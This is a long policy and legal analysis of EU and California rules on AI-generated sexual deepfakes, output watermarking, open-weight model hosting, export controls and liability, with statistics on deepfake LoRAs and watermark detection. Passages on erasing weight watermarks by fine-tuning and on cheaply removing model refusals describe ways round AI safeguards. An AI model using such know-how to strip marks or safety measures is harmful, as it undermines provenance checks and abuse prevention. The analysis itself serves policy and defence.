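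Recital 14 describes the ban as "closely tailored", since it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows consent. This is a fair description of the legal text, but a filter cannot apply it so precisely. A filter can detect a nude body and a face, but it cannot reliably determine whether the face belongs to a real person. Some overblocking is very likely on general services, because a provider risks a fine if it lets a banned picture through but loses at most one customer's goodwill if it blocks a lawful painting. That may be acceptable to prevent sexual images of real people, though it will affect artists and sex educators more than others.

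In October, Shultz and colleagues asked the EU to extend the new rules to gateway sites and to the misuse of open-weight models. They also criticise existing EU law for placing its strongest duties on the largest platforms, when most of the harm is on small sites, many of them offshore. The ban applies to providers of any size, including foreign companies that supply the EU market, but identifying an anonymous operator abroad and collecting a fine from it is difficult.

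### Penalties and the first days of enforcement

The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for failing to document a general-purpose model. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is whichever amount is lower. For this ban, the reduction does not apply to companies in the next size class, which the EU calls small mid-caps.

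| Provider | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with turnover of €1 million | €70,000 | €70,000 |
| Small mid-cap with turnover of €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company with turnover of €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

The reduction makes sense for a start-up whose filter turns out to be inadequate, but less so for a small business that exists to make fake nude images of people, which could treat €70,000 as a cost of trading. An order to stop would matter more to such a business than the fine. National criminal law can add to the pressure, and recital 15 confirms that the ban does not prevent prosecution, as long as nobody is punished twice for the same conduct.

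National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. Recital 31 gives the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and recital 32 does the same for systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office would therefore normally deal with Grok on X, and with releases A, B and C if the image generator counts as a general-purpose model. A national authority would deal with an independent company that builds a nudification app on someone else's open weights.

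Not every country is ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times reports that a week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. In Germany, enforcement falls to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which according to Köver received more than 40 new posts for its tasks. The European Commission's announcement of 2 December, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, says that people can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. Victims in a country without a working authority may need to go to court.

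On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what the companies do to prevent it. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, not the new ban. The requests are a quick way to reduce casual use, because people often find these tools through app stores, but they have little effect on someone who already has an open model and a LoRA on a home computer.

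The Commission also published draft guidelines on the two prohibitions and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. For open-weight developers, the final version will be most useful if it gives worked examples of a deleted filter, a third party's add-on and a file of weights released on its own. Developers would then know what the authorities expect before publishing anything.

### Criminal offences in the United Kingdom

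The United Kingdom has new offences that cover nudification tools, and the Home Office has issued guidance on them for police officers, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). British and American rules also require the removal of AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues, while the EU has set no fixed deadline. A removal deadline applies to published images, so it works the same way whether an image came from a hosted service or a downloaded model.

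Britain's approach to child abuse material avoids the EU's difficulty with bare weights. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating such material, with up to five years in prison. It defined a generator to include any program and any information in electronic form. That definition would cover a LoRA trained on abuse images, whether or not it counts as an AI system, and merely keeping the file at home would be an offence. The offence would not cover a general image generator with a weak filter, because nobody made or adapted that generator for creating abuse material.

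## Marking AI output when the marking can be removed

The ban on sexual deepfakes covers a small part of what image generators produce. For most other output, the AI Act requires only marking, a machine-readable sign that AI made or altered the content. A newspaper that receives a picture of a flood could use the mark to learn that it came from a generator. In releases A and B, the company can mark every picture before it leaves the server. In release C, the user controls the software that adds most kinds of mark, and the only kind built into the model can weaken if someone trains it further.

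### How marks work

The simplest mark is a note in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside a picture, such as its date. The company's software signs the note with a private key, a number that only the company has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the note. A valid signature is therefore good evidence of where a picture came from, but a picture without one may still have come from the company's software, since a screenshot creates a new file without the note.

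A watermark changes the content itself. Some programs add one after an image is generated by slightly changing many pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but a detector can find. The pattern covers the whole image, so it can survive a screenshot or cropping. Other watermarks are added during generation. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and separate software then picks one. If that software slightly favours certain words, it leaves a statistical trace in the text.

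A developer can also train the weights themselves to leave such a trace, and then no separate program is necessary.

| Mark | Service the company runs (A and B) | Downloaded copy (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The company signs every file with a key it keeps secret | The user can skip the signing or misuse a key supplied with the software |
| Watermark added after generation | The company decides whether the program runs | The user can delete the program |
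| Watermark added during generation | The company controls the software that picks the words | The user can replace that software |
| Watermark trained into the weights | Works, though the company has easier options | Stays during ordinary use; further training can weaken it |

If a downloadable generator comes with a signing key, anyone who extracts the key can use it to sign other files, including real photographs. A politician's supporters could mark a genuine picture of him taking a bribe as AI-made, and the signature would pass verification. A developer that also signs pictures on its own website should therefore use a different key for its downloadable software, so that a key leaked from the software does not discredit the website's signatures too.

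### A test for watermarked text

One common type of text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort all possible next words into two halves, called green and red, and makes the green words slightly more likely. The sorting changes at every step, so readers don't notice the bias. A detector with the key repeats the sorting and counts the green words.

If half of all words count as green by chance, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100. Suppose the detector finds 120. The z-score shows how unusual that is:

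z = (120 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8

The bottom of the fraction, about 7.1, is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies between unmarked texts. The count here is 2.8 standard deviations above the average. About three in every 1,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

If human-written text reaches a given detection score 0.3% of the time, a school that tested 10,000 essays written by its pupils would get about 30 false alarms. A teacher who treated each one as proof would punish about 30 innocent children. Such a score is a reason to look further, but it does not make it 99.7% certain that the text is AI-made. A careful user would require a higher score before accusing anybody.

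Short texts make this much harder. In the table below, 60% of the words are green each time, and only the length changes.

| Words | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | z | Unmarked texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 800 | 400 | 480 | 5.7 | About 1 in 100 million |

Quadrupling the number of words only doubles the z-score. A 50-word text would need 35 green words, or 70%, to reach 2.8. The software could reach that share by favouring green words more strongly, but it would then choose unsuitable words more often, making the writing worse.

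Editing also weakens the result. If someone rewrites half of the 200 words, the untouched half should contain about 60 green words and the rewritten half about 50. The total is then 110, and z falls to 1.4. Predictable text is also hard to mark, because a model quoting a well-known poem has almost no freedom to choose green words. The formula also assumes that each word is independent evidence, so a detector must count a repeated phrase only once.

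### How long a watermark in the weights lasts

The green-word method suits a hosted chatbot because the company runs the software that picks the words. Users of an open model have full control over that step, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025). The researchers therefore examined whether watermarks for open models are durable, meaning that they survive common changes to the model such as fine-tuning, merging (blending several models) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on a smaller computer). They found that the existing methods were not durable.

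Most of these changes are made for reasons unrelated to watermarks. About two-thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs linked to the removal of safeguards were compressed copies. A watermark that cannot survive compression would be missing from many of the copies people use, even if nobody had tried to remove it.

*OpenStamp* (2026) tests newer watermarks against both deliberate and accidental damage. The researchers tried to erase the watermark from a marked version of Meta's Llama-2-7B by training it further, testing the model every 500 steps, up to 2,500 steps and about 60 million tokens. This was a fairly modest attack, using a fifth as much text as the longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. To test accidental damage, they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, as many ordinary users do, and also quantized it.

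The tests measured how many marked texts a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, a more lenient standard than the score of 2.8 above. At that rate, the school with 10,000 honest essays would get 100 false alarms.

How durable a watermark appears also depends on the text used to test it. *OpenStamp* cites earlier work in which a watermark stayed strong in general text after instruction fine-tuning but weakened in answers to instructions. Chatbots mostly produce such answers, so a developer that tested only general text could badly overestimate how well its watermark would last.

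Another experiment suggests how a watermark might become harder to remove. Researchers reset the layer that turns the model's internal calculations into words, then retrained only that layer. After 800 million tokens of retraining, the model's predictions of the next token were still about as uncertain as a choice among 352 equally likely tokens, so it could not have written usable text. An attacker cannot just remove a layer like this to get rid of a watermark in it, though the watermark may still fade.

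Both studies used language models, so they do not show how long a watermark in an image generator like release C would last.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as made or altered by AI. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, considering the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

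The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) says providers do not have to mark content generated before 2 August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the article, and the AI Office also enforces it for the systems it supervises.

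A spell-checker or a program that crops pictures does not have to mark its results, because it only assists with standard editing or barely changes the input. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists source code and very short sequences of letters or numbers among the exempt outputs.

William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* notes that Article 50 applies fully to open-source systems. But the article covers only systems, so it doesn't require a company that publishes just a model to mark output.

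In release A, the company must mark every picture from its website. In release B, a business customer that puts the generator into its own photo app is the provider of the app and must make sure its pictures carry marks. It can rely on the company's marks but remains responsible if they are missing. The company should not let customers switch off marking in the same menu as the violence filter, since Article 50(2) has no exception for customers who prefer unmarked pictures. China lets providers omit the visible label at a user's request but still requires a hidden one.

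As with the ban on sexual deepfakes, Release C raises the question of whether the download is a system. If it is, the company has to include marking. The company could argue that a marking program that runs by default is enough, because a user who controls the software can defeat any known technique. An authority could answer that a watermark in the weights is also feasible, even if it fades. Current measurements support the company's argument, but that could change as the techniques improve.

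If release C is only a model, the duty begins when someone builds a system from it. A start-up that puts the weights into an app for the EU market must add its own marks. Someone who downloads the weights and makes pictures for personal use has no duty under the article. A business that publishes a deepfake must label it visibly under Article 50(4), whether or not the file contains a hidden mark.

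### The code of practice and the guidelines

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how to comply. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, and it is separate from the 2025 code for general-purpose models. It calls for most providers to use two layers of marking: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. About 190 organisations had signed by 31 July. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a provider that does not sign has to show that its own methods are equally adequate.

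Using both metadata and a watermark makes sense because they fail in different ways. A screenshot removes the metadata but may leave the watermark, while heavy editing may destroy the watermark but leave the metadata. One layer is enough for a product that keeps its output inside a closed physical device, and for plain text, which has nowhere to store metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, needs no mark. The code sets the limit there because current techniques have at least basic reliability from that length, and its drafters expect the limit to fall.

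Providers must also offer a detector, normally for free. They may restrict access to detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead, as the z-score example shows. By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a newspaper does not have to try every company's detector.

A provider may choose to log its output by keeping a copy of each text it generates, or a fingerprint of each picture, and comparing suspicious content with these records. Unlike an ordinary hash, a fingerprint still matches after small changes to a picture. Under the code, logging and fingerprinting cannot replace marks, and the code rules out any general commitment to keep prompts. The company could not use this method for release C because it never receives the pictures.

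The code requires providers to keep their signing keys confidential, except where running the software on the user's computer makes that impossible. Providers must also forbid people to remove metadata marks, except for legitimate purposes such as research. For open-source systems and models, they need only tell users in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice. This avoids a conflict with the AI Act's open-source exemption.

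The European Commission published its non-binding guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that they would become applicable only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. By 5 November, the page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. The wait made little practical difference, because Article 50 applies with or without guidelines.

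### How the drafts dropped the demand on open-weight developers

The first draft of the code, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025), was much stricter about open weights. It would have required every signatory that released an open-weight model to build a watermark into the weights during training. It would also have required developers of generative models in general to mark output at the model level and to supply a detector before release.

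The draft's own glossary described the security of such a watermark as "inherently limited", because the key has to come with the model, at least implicitly.

In the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* of 5 March 2026, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) removed the measure on open weights and only encouraged developers to mark output at the model level. They explained that they had made elements voluntary where these went beyond the Act's obligations. The final code kept this approach.

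| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights of open-weight models | Required | No separate measure | No separate measure |
| Marking by developers of generative models | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Removing marks from open-source releases | Terms or documentation must forbid it | Enough to alert users | Enough to alert users |
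| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional |
| Confidential signing keys | No specific rule | Required | Required, except where local use makes it impossible |

Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) pointed out that the change shifts work to companies that build systems, since they can no longer assume that a model comes with a watermark. The maker of an image app can manage this by adding a watermark to finished pictures, without changing the model. Cooley also thought business customers might demand watermarks by contract.

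WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, urged the drafters to restore the measure. It argued that without it, no marking duty would apply at any stage to private and informal use of open weights, which is where people spreading disinformation operate. Under its proposal, developers would add watermarks during training, people who fine-tune models would preserve them where feasible, and hosts would make sure models keep or receive them. WITNESS accepted that current techniques cannot fully withstand aggressive fine-tuning or merging, but argued that imperfect watermarks still create some friction.

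The drafters had the better legal argument, because Article 50(2) applies to systems and a code that explains the article is poorly suited to creating a new duty for models. WITNESS, however, considered the measure within the Act's scope.

WITNESS is right that a weak watermark would catch some people, mainly those who share AI pictures without thinking about marks. But a disinformation group has the strongest reason to remove the watermark and is more likely than most to have the skill, so the measure would have worked worst against the people WITNESS most wanted to reach. A newspaper that expected all AI pictures to contain watermarks might also have accepted an unmarked fake as real. Encouraging such watermarks is reasonable while they remain fragile. If outside tests show that one survives common changes, the case for a legal duty will be much stronger, though lawmakers would then have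 to amend the Act.

### California's AI Transparency Act

In October 2025, AB 853 amended California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) and delayed its start to 2 August 2026. The Act covers developers whose generative AI systems are open to the public in California and attract more than a million people a month (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 853*, 2025).

These developers must provide a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label and put a hidden label in the content. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the hidden label should, where feasible and reasonable, include the developer, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The hidden label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. According to LexBlog, the duties cover images, video and audio but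 not text, so California needs no 200-token threshold.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* is stricter than the EU's code about what happens after a developer licenses its system to others. The contract must require the licensee to maintain the system's ability to add the hidden label. If the developer discovers that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

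### Revoking a licence for downloaded weights

If the image generator has enough users to fall under the Act, and the company learns at 10:00 on Monday that a licensee has disabled the hidden label, it must revoke the licence by 10:00 on Friday. The effect of revocation depends on how the licensee got the generator.

| Licensee | What the company can do by Friday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A photo app that uses the company's cloud service (B) | Revoke the licence and close the account | The app can no longer make pictures with the generator |
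| A known business that runs a licensed copy on its own computers | Send a notice of revocation | The business must stop, but the company may have to sue to make it do so |
| An anonymous person who downloaded the weights (C) | Announce that the licence has ended | The copy keeps working, and the person may never hear of it |

The clause works well for the photo app and fairly well for the known business, which can be identified and located and has something to lose. It has almost no effect on anonymous users. If the company finds an altered copy on Hugging Face, it can revoke the uploader's licence and ask the site to remove the file, but it cannot identify everyone who has already downloaded it.

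The 96-hour limit also gives developers a reason not to search for altered copies, because they only have to revoke a licence if they know of a violation. A duty to make reasonable searches would remove this incentive, though it would add to developers' costs.

Some open-source licences do not satisfy the clause. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence grants an irrevocable copyright licence, subject to its conditions, and none of those conditions requires users to keep a marking function. A developer covered by the California Act would need different terms. But forbidding users to remove the marking function restricts modification, so a developer that adds such terms for California could lose the EU's open-source exemption. It could accept the extra paperwork in Europe or offer different licences in the two places, although the file would be the same and anyone could pass it on.

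The threshold is also hard to apply to downloaded models. A website's operator can count its monthly users, but the developer of release C can count only downloads, and one download may serve a single hobbyist or an app with a million customers.

### Platforms and cameras

AB 853 adds duties for companies that can act when the developer cannot. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, from 2027 platforms that host generative AI systems may not distribute any that fail to add the required labels, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation. A hosting site that learned a copy of release C had lost its marking function would have to stop offering it. This would do more than revoking an anonymous user's licence, because the file would disappear from the place where most people look for it, although existing copies would still work.

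California's rule for hosts could have a larger effect on bare weights than on packages that include a marking program. Such a package labels its pictures by default, but bare weights produce unlabelled pictures unless the developer has trained a watermark into the weights. If California treats a file of weights as a generative AI system, the rule could push developers towards the kind of watermark that the EU's drafters decided not to require. The watermark would also have to carry the details in the hidden label, as far as that is feasible, which is harder than leaving a simple trace.

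From 2027, large online platforms such as Instagram and X must also detect and disclose provenance data, according to LegiPlex's *California AI Transparency Act*. Provenance data is information about where content came from, such as signed metadata. Users now have to find the right detector and upload a picture to it, which few people will do for something they see in passing. A platform can check every upload automatically, but it will find nothing in a picture from a generator whose user turned off the marks.

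From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users embed a hidden label in what they record (GovBuddy, *AB 853*, 2025). This approach does not depend on the cooperation of people who make fakes. A photographer who wants a newspaper to trust her picture of a flood has good reason to leave the label on, and the camera can keep its signing key in a protected chip. But older cameras will lack the feature, and some photographers will turn it off to protect themselves or their sources, so for many years an unlabelled picture could still be genuine.

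## Duties and liability of those who host or modify a model

Before an open-weight model reaches its users, a website often stores the file, a hobbyist or business may change it, and another company may run it for customers who never download it. Some of these hosts and modifiers can see or stop misuse that the developer cannot. EU law requires download sites to act on reports of illegal files and treats some people who modify a high-risk system as its provider. A new directive also lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software marketed after 9 December 2026. These rules have little effect on a person who runs an unfiltered copy at home.

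### From the developer to the user

Suppose a stranger downloads the image generator in release C, trains a LoRA (a small add-on file) that undresses people in photographs, and uploads it to another site. A company then hosts both on its servers and sells access to them.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | What they can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public copies and complaints | Its own future releases | Its tests and versions |
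| Download site | Files, descriptions, sample pictures and accounts | Uploads, downloads and accounts | Who uploaded a file, and how often people downloaded it |
| Modifier | Its own training data and tests | Publication of the altered model | What it changed |
| Company that rents out computing | The customer and the amount of computing | The customer's account | Identity and billing details |
| Company that runs the model for others | Requests and outputs | Requests, outputs and accounts | Requests, settings and filter results |
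| Private user | Everything they make | Their own use | Whatever they choose |

Only the company that runs a model can watch for misuse by other people as it happens. The operator of a download site may be able to tell what a LoRA is for, but does not see the images people make with it on their own computers.

### Deepfake add-ons on download sites

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the most detailed count of image models that imitate real people. It covers every model on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. These 34,439 models had 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRAs.

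The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two popular families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They left out rarely used models and sorted the other 15,349 by hand. Just over 2,000 were made to imitate an identifiable person, and 96% of those targeted women. Fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, a LoRA could be made in 15 minutes on a home computer with a good graphics card.

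These figures count model files, not sexual images. The researchers chose not to generate images and relied on uploaders to tag their models correctly. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for harmful purposes on eight sites, but only 935 of these imitated real people. The total needs care because the researchers counted each version and each site's copy separately, and defined "harmful" as anything that at least one of the sites restricts, including sexual content without real people and copies of copyrighted characters.

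Civitai also ran a market where users could pay others to make models or pictures. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 requests from about its first 14 months. They confirmed that 323 were for deepfakes of real people, some of them explicit despite the site's rules.

### What removals achieved

Until 2025, Civitai's rules mostly covered what visitors could see on the site. Users could upload a model of a real actress as long as the sample pictures were not sexual. In May 2025 the site banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

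Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but users had already begun copying them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 there under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its old name or hash and linked to the new copy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's story.

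Hugging Face's rules were unclear about whether users could host models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly all such models. 404 Media found a ban on sexual content made without consent, but nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people.

Later research suggests that copies of removed models are easy to find. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a section of the message board 4chan where people request and share fake sexual images. Nearly all the explicit models that users shared there came through one archive site, and 63% of the models on that site had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. Because an archive contains only the models that someone saved, this figure doesn't show what share of all removed models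 survive. In a broader sample, Wang and colleagues found that 12% of harmful models remained accessible after a ban elsewhere.

The removals probably made the models harder for casual users to find, since someone who searches Hugging Face for an actress's name will not find a file called "Test model". But none of these studies measured whether people made fewer fake images afterwards. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked at activity on three forums after a large deepfake site closed and a US law against such images became almost certain to pass. Its results suggest that such measures may move the activity elsewhere instead of reducing it.

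Checking files before publication has worked better, at least for the worst material. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and their own search found no models for photorealistic images of minors. Wang and colleagues later classified 1,105 models across the eight sites as showing minors in sexual contexts, though their category also covered non-realistic images.

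### What the Digital Services Act requires of a download site

Under Article 2(5) in Osborne Clarke's text, the AI Act does not change the Digital Services Act's liability rules for online intermediaries. A site that stores users' files is not liable for an illegal file if it does not know about it and removes it promptly after finding out. The site must let people report illegal content electronically and must normally give the uploader reasons for a removal. Larger platforms must also handle appeals and suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material. Governments may not require a site to monitor everything it stores.

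A report counts as knowledge only if a careful company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A report of a sample picture showing a real woman with her clothes digitally removed would usually meet this test. A report of a LoRA called "Test model" may not, because the file contains only numbers and it is unclear whether an add-on falls under the AI Act's ban on sexual deepfakes. A victim who reports such a LoRA should include evidence of what it produces, such as its page on an archive site.

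A site can lose this protection by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Storing a LoRA is fairly passive, but a site that generates images for visitors on its own servers is running an AI system and can hardly claim that it merely stores content.

The position is less clear for a site that offers somebody else's high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. Under Article 24 of the AI Act, a distributor must check that a high-risk system has its CE marking (the sign that a product meets EU rules), a declaration of conformity and instructions. A company that selects and promotes hiring tools for European customers looks like a distributor. The operator of a site that merely stores users' uploads would argue that the uploader supplies the tool. The Act does not specify whether storing uploads makes a site a distributor. California's duties for platforms,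 which apply from 2027, are clearer but concern missing AI labels.

### Companies that run open models for others

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. A company loads the weights onto its own servers and sells access through an API, often to customers who lack a powerful enough computer. Because the company controls the copy its customers use, it can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts just as the developer of a closed model can, even though the weights are public.

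404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an early example. OctoML generated pictures for visitors to Civitai's website, and OctoML executives said that some "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML could discover this because the prompts went through its system, but the developers of the underlying models could not see them.

The share of all open-weight use that passes through these companies is hard to estimate because nobody can count the requests people make on their own computers. Wang and colleagues provide a partial figure for harmful image models. They found two companies offering API access to 3,930 of the models in their study, or about 16%. A regulator could therefore deal with thousands of models by contacting two companies. Determined users could still download many of them, but people without the right computer or skills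 would have fewer options.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues against export controls but says that firms that provide access to models are often the best positioned to act. A law could require these firms, like the host of release B, to keep some filters on and record changes to the rest. The duty should depend on who runs the model, since a customer can do the same harm with a hosted open model as with a closed one.

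### Identity checks for rented computing

People who want to train or run a model can also rent chips from a cloud company and install the software themselves. A "know your customer" rule, a term borrowed from banking, would require the cloud company to verify its customers' identities, keep their details and perhaps report very large training runs. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. It never took effect, and a year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

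Identity checks on cloud customers work better for identifying who trains a leading model than who removes its safeguards. A training run of 10^26 FLOP occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a cloud company is likely to notice it. Removing a model's refusals can take millions of times less compute, so it looks like any other small job to a cloud company. Someone can also make a deepfake LoRA on a home computer without using a cloud company.

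If a government required identity checks on everyone who rents a single chip for an afternoon, it would mostly collect the details of students and small businesses. The case for checks is stronger for hosted models with dangerous abilities, because the company can see the customer's requests as well as their identity, and can give a verified security firm wider access than an anonymous account.

### Export controls before and after publication

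Export controls limit what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule did not control open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

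The order that led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 went further, because it also covered access to a hosted model. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Export controls can stop a hosted service within hours, but they also cut off lawful users if the company does not know who its customers are.

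Such an order does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. For example, a government could restrict chip sales or the publication of new weights.

Requiring a licence for each foreign download would also force download sites to check every user's identity. According to a Just Security commentary, this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse in the United States. An American with a verified account could still remove a model's safeguards, and anyone with a copy could pass it on.

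Much of the 2026 debate was about Chinese models entering the United States. A Lawfare commentary reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table" and that the dispute extended to liability for companies that host Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over claims that they had copied American models. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, so adding Moonshot AI would make it harder for the company to buy American technology but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading its Kimi models.

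Liability for hosting could lead American companies to stop running Chinese models. Their customers could then download the weights or use a host abroad, which would replace a service that can filter and log with one that the US government cannot supervise. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but also opposes exempting their developers from duties to reduce foreseeable risks.

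### When a modifier becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Article 25 of the AI Act moves the provider's duties to whoever makes certain changes to a system. It applies to high-risk systems, so the hiring tool that ranks job applicants is a better example than the image generator, which the article would not normally affect.

| What happens | Example | New provider |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts their own name on a high-risk system | A recruitment agency sells the hiring tool as its own product | The agency, although a contract can divide the work differently |
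| Someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk | An employer removes the tool's bias check | The employer, if the change affects compliance and the original provider did not plan for it |
| Someone gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose | A company sets up a general office chatbot to rank applicants | The company |

The employer in the last row can become a provider by giving the chatbot new instructions, without changing any weights. For general-purpose models, the amount of computing used decides when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The test applied to the employer is more sensible, because a change that takes little computing can have serious consequences for applicants.

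The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The amended article requires it to share enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many makers of general chatbots will probably do so. An employer that ignores such a statement would still have to meet the provider's duties, without the maker's help.

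The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models.

The developer of an open-weight language model apparently needs an agreement with the companies that use it, although the publisher of a free logging tool does not. This is awkward because thousands of companies may download the model without contacting the developer, and a standard licence is unlikely to promise them technical help. A careful maker of hiring tools should get the agreement before building on a model, or choose a developer that sells support.

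These duties will start when the other postponed high-risk rules do.

### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it does not give victims compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), victims can claim compensation from manufacturers for some kinds of harm caused by defective products, without having to prove negligence. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether installed or used through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

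The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone is not enough for a claim, so a rejected job applicant would usually have to rely on another law, such as anti-discrimination law.

Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an image model is therefore not liable under the directive, even if a business builds the model into an app, though the business is liable for the app. A company that charges for its software, or takes personal data in return and uses that data for more than security or compatibility, cannot rely on this exclusion. It is less certain how courts will treat a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services. They may also have to decide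 whether a bare file of weights is software, because the directive's recitals treat plain source code as information.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. A modification can be substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and creates or increases a hazard. Small changes do not count, and a private person who alters a model for their own use is not a manufacturer, so Gomes's statement that deployers of modified models bear product liability under the directive is too broad.

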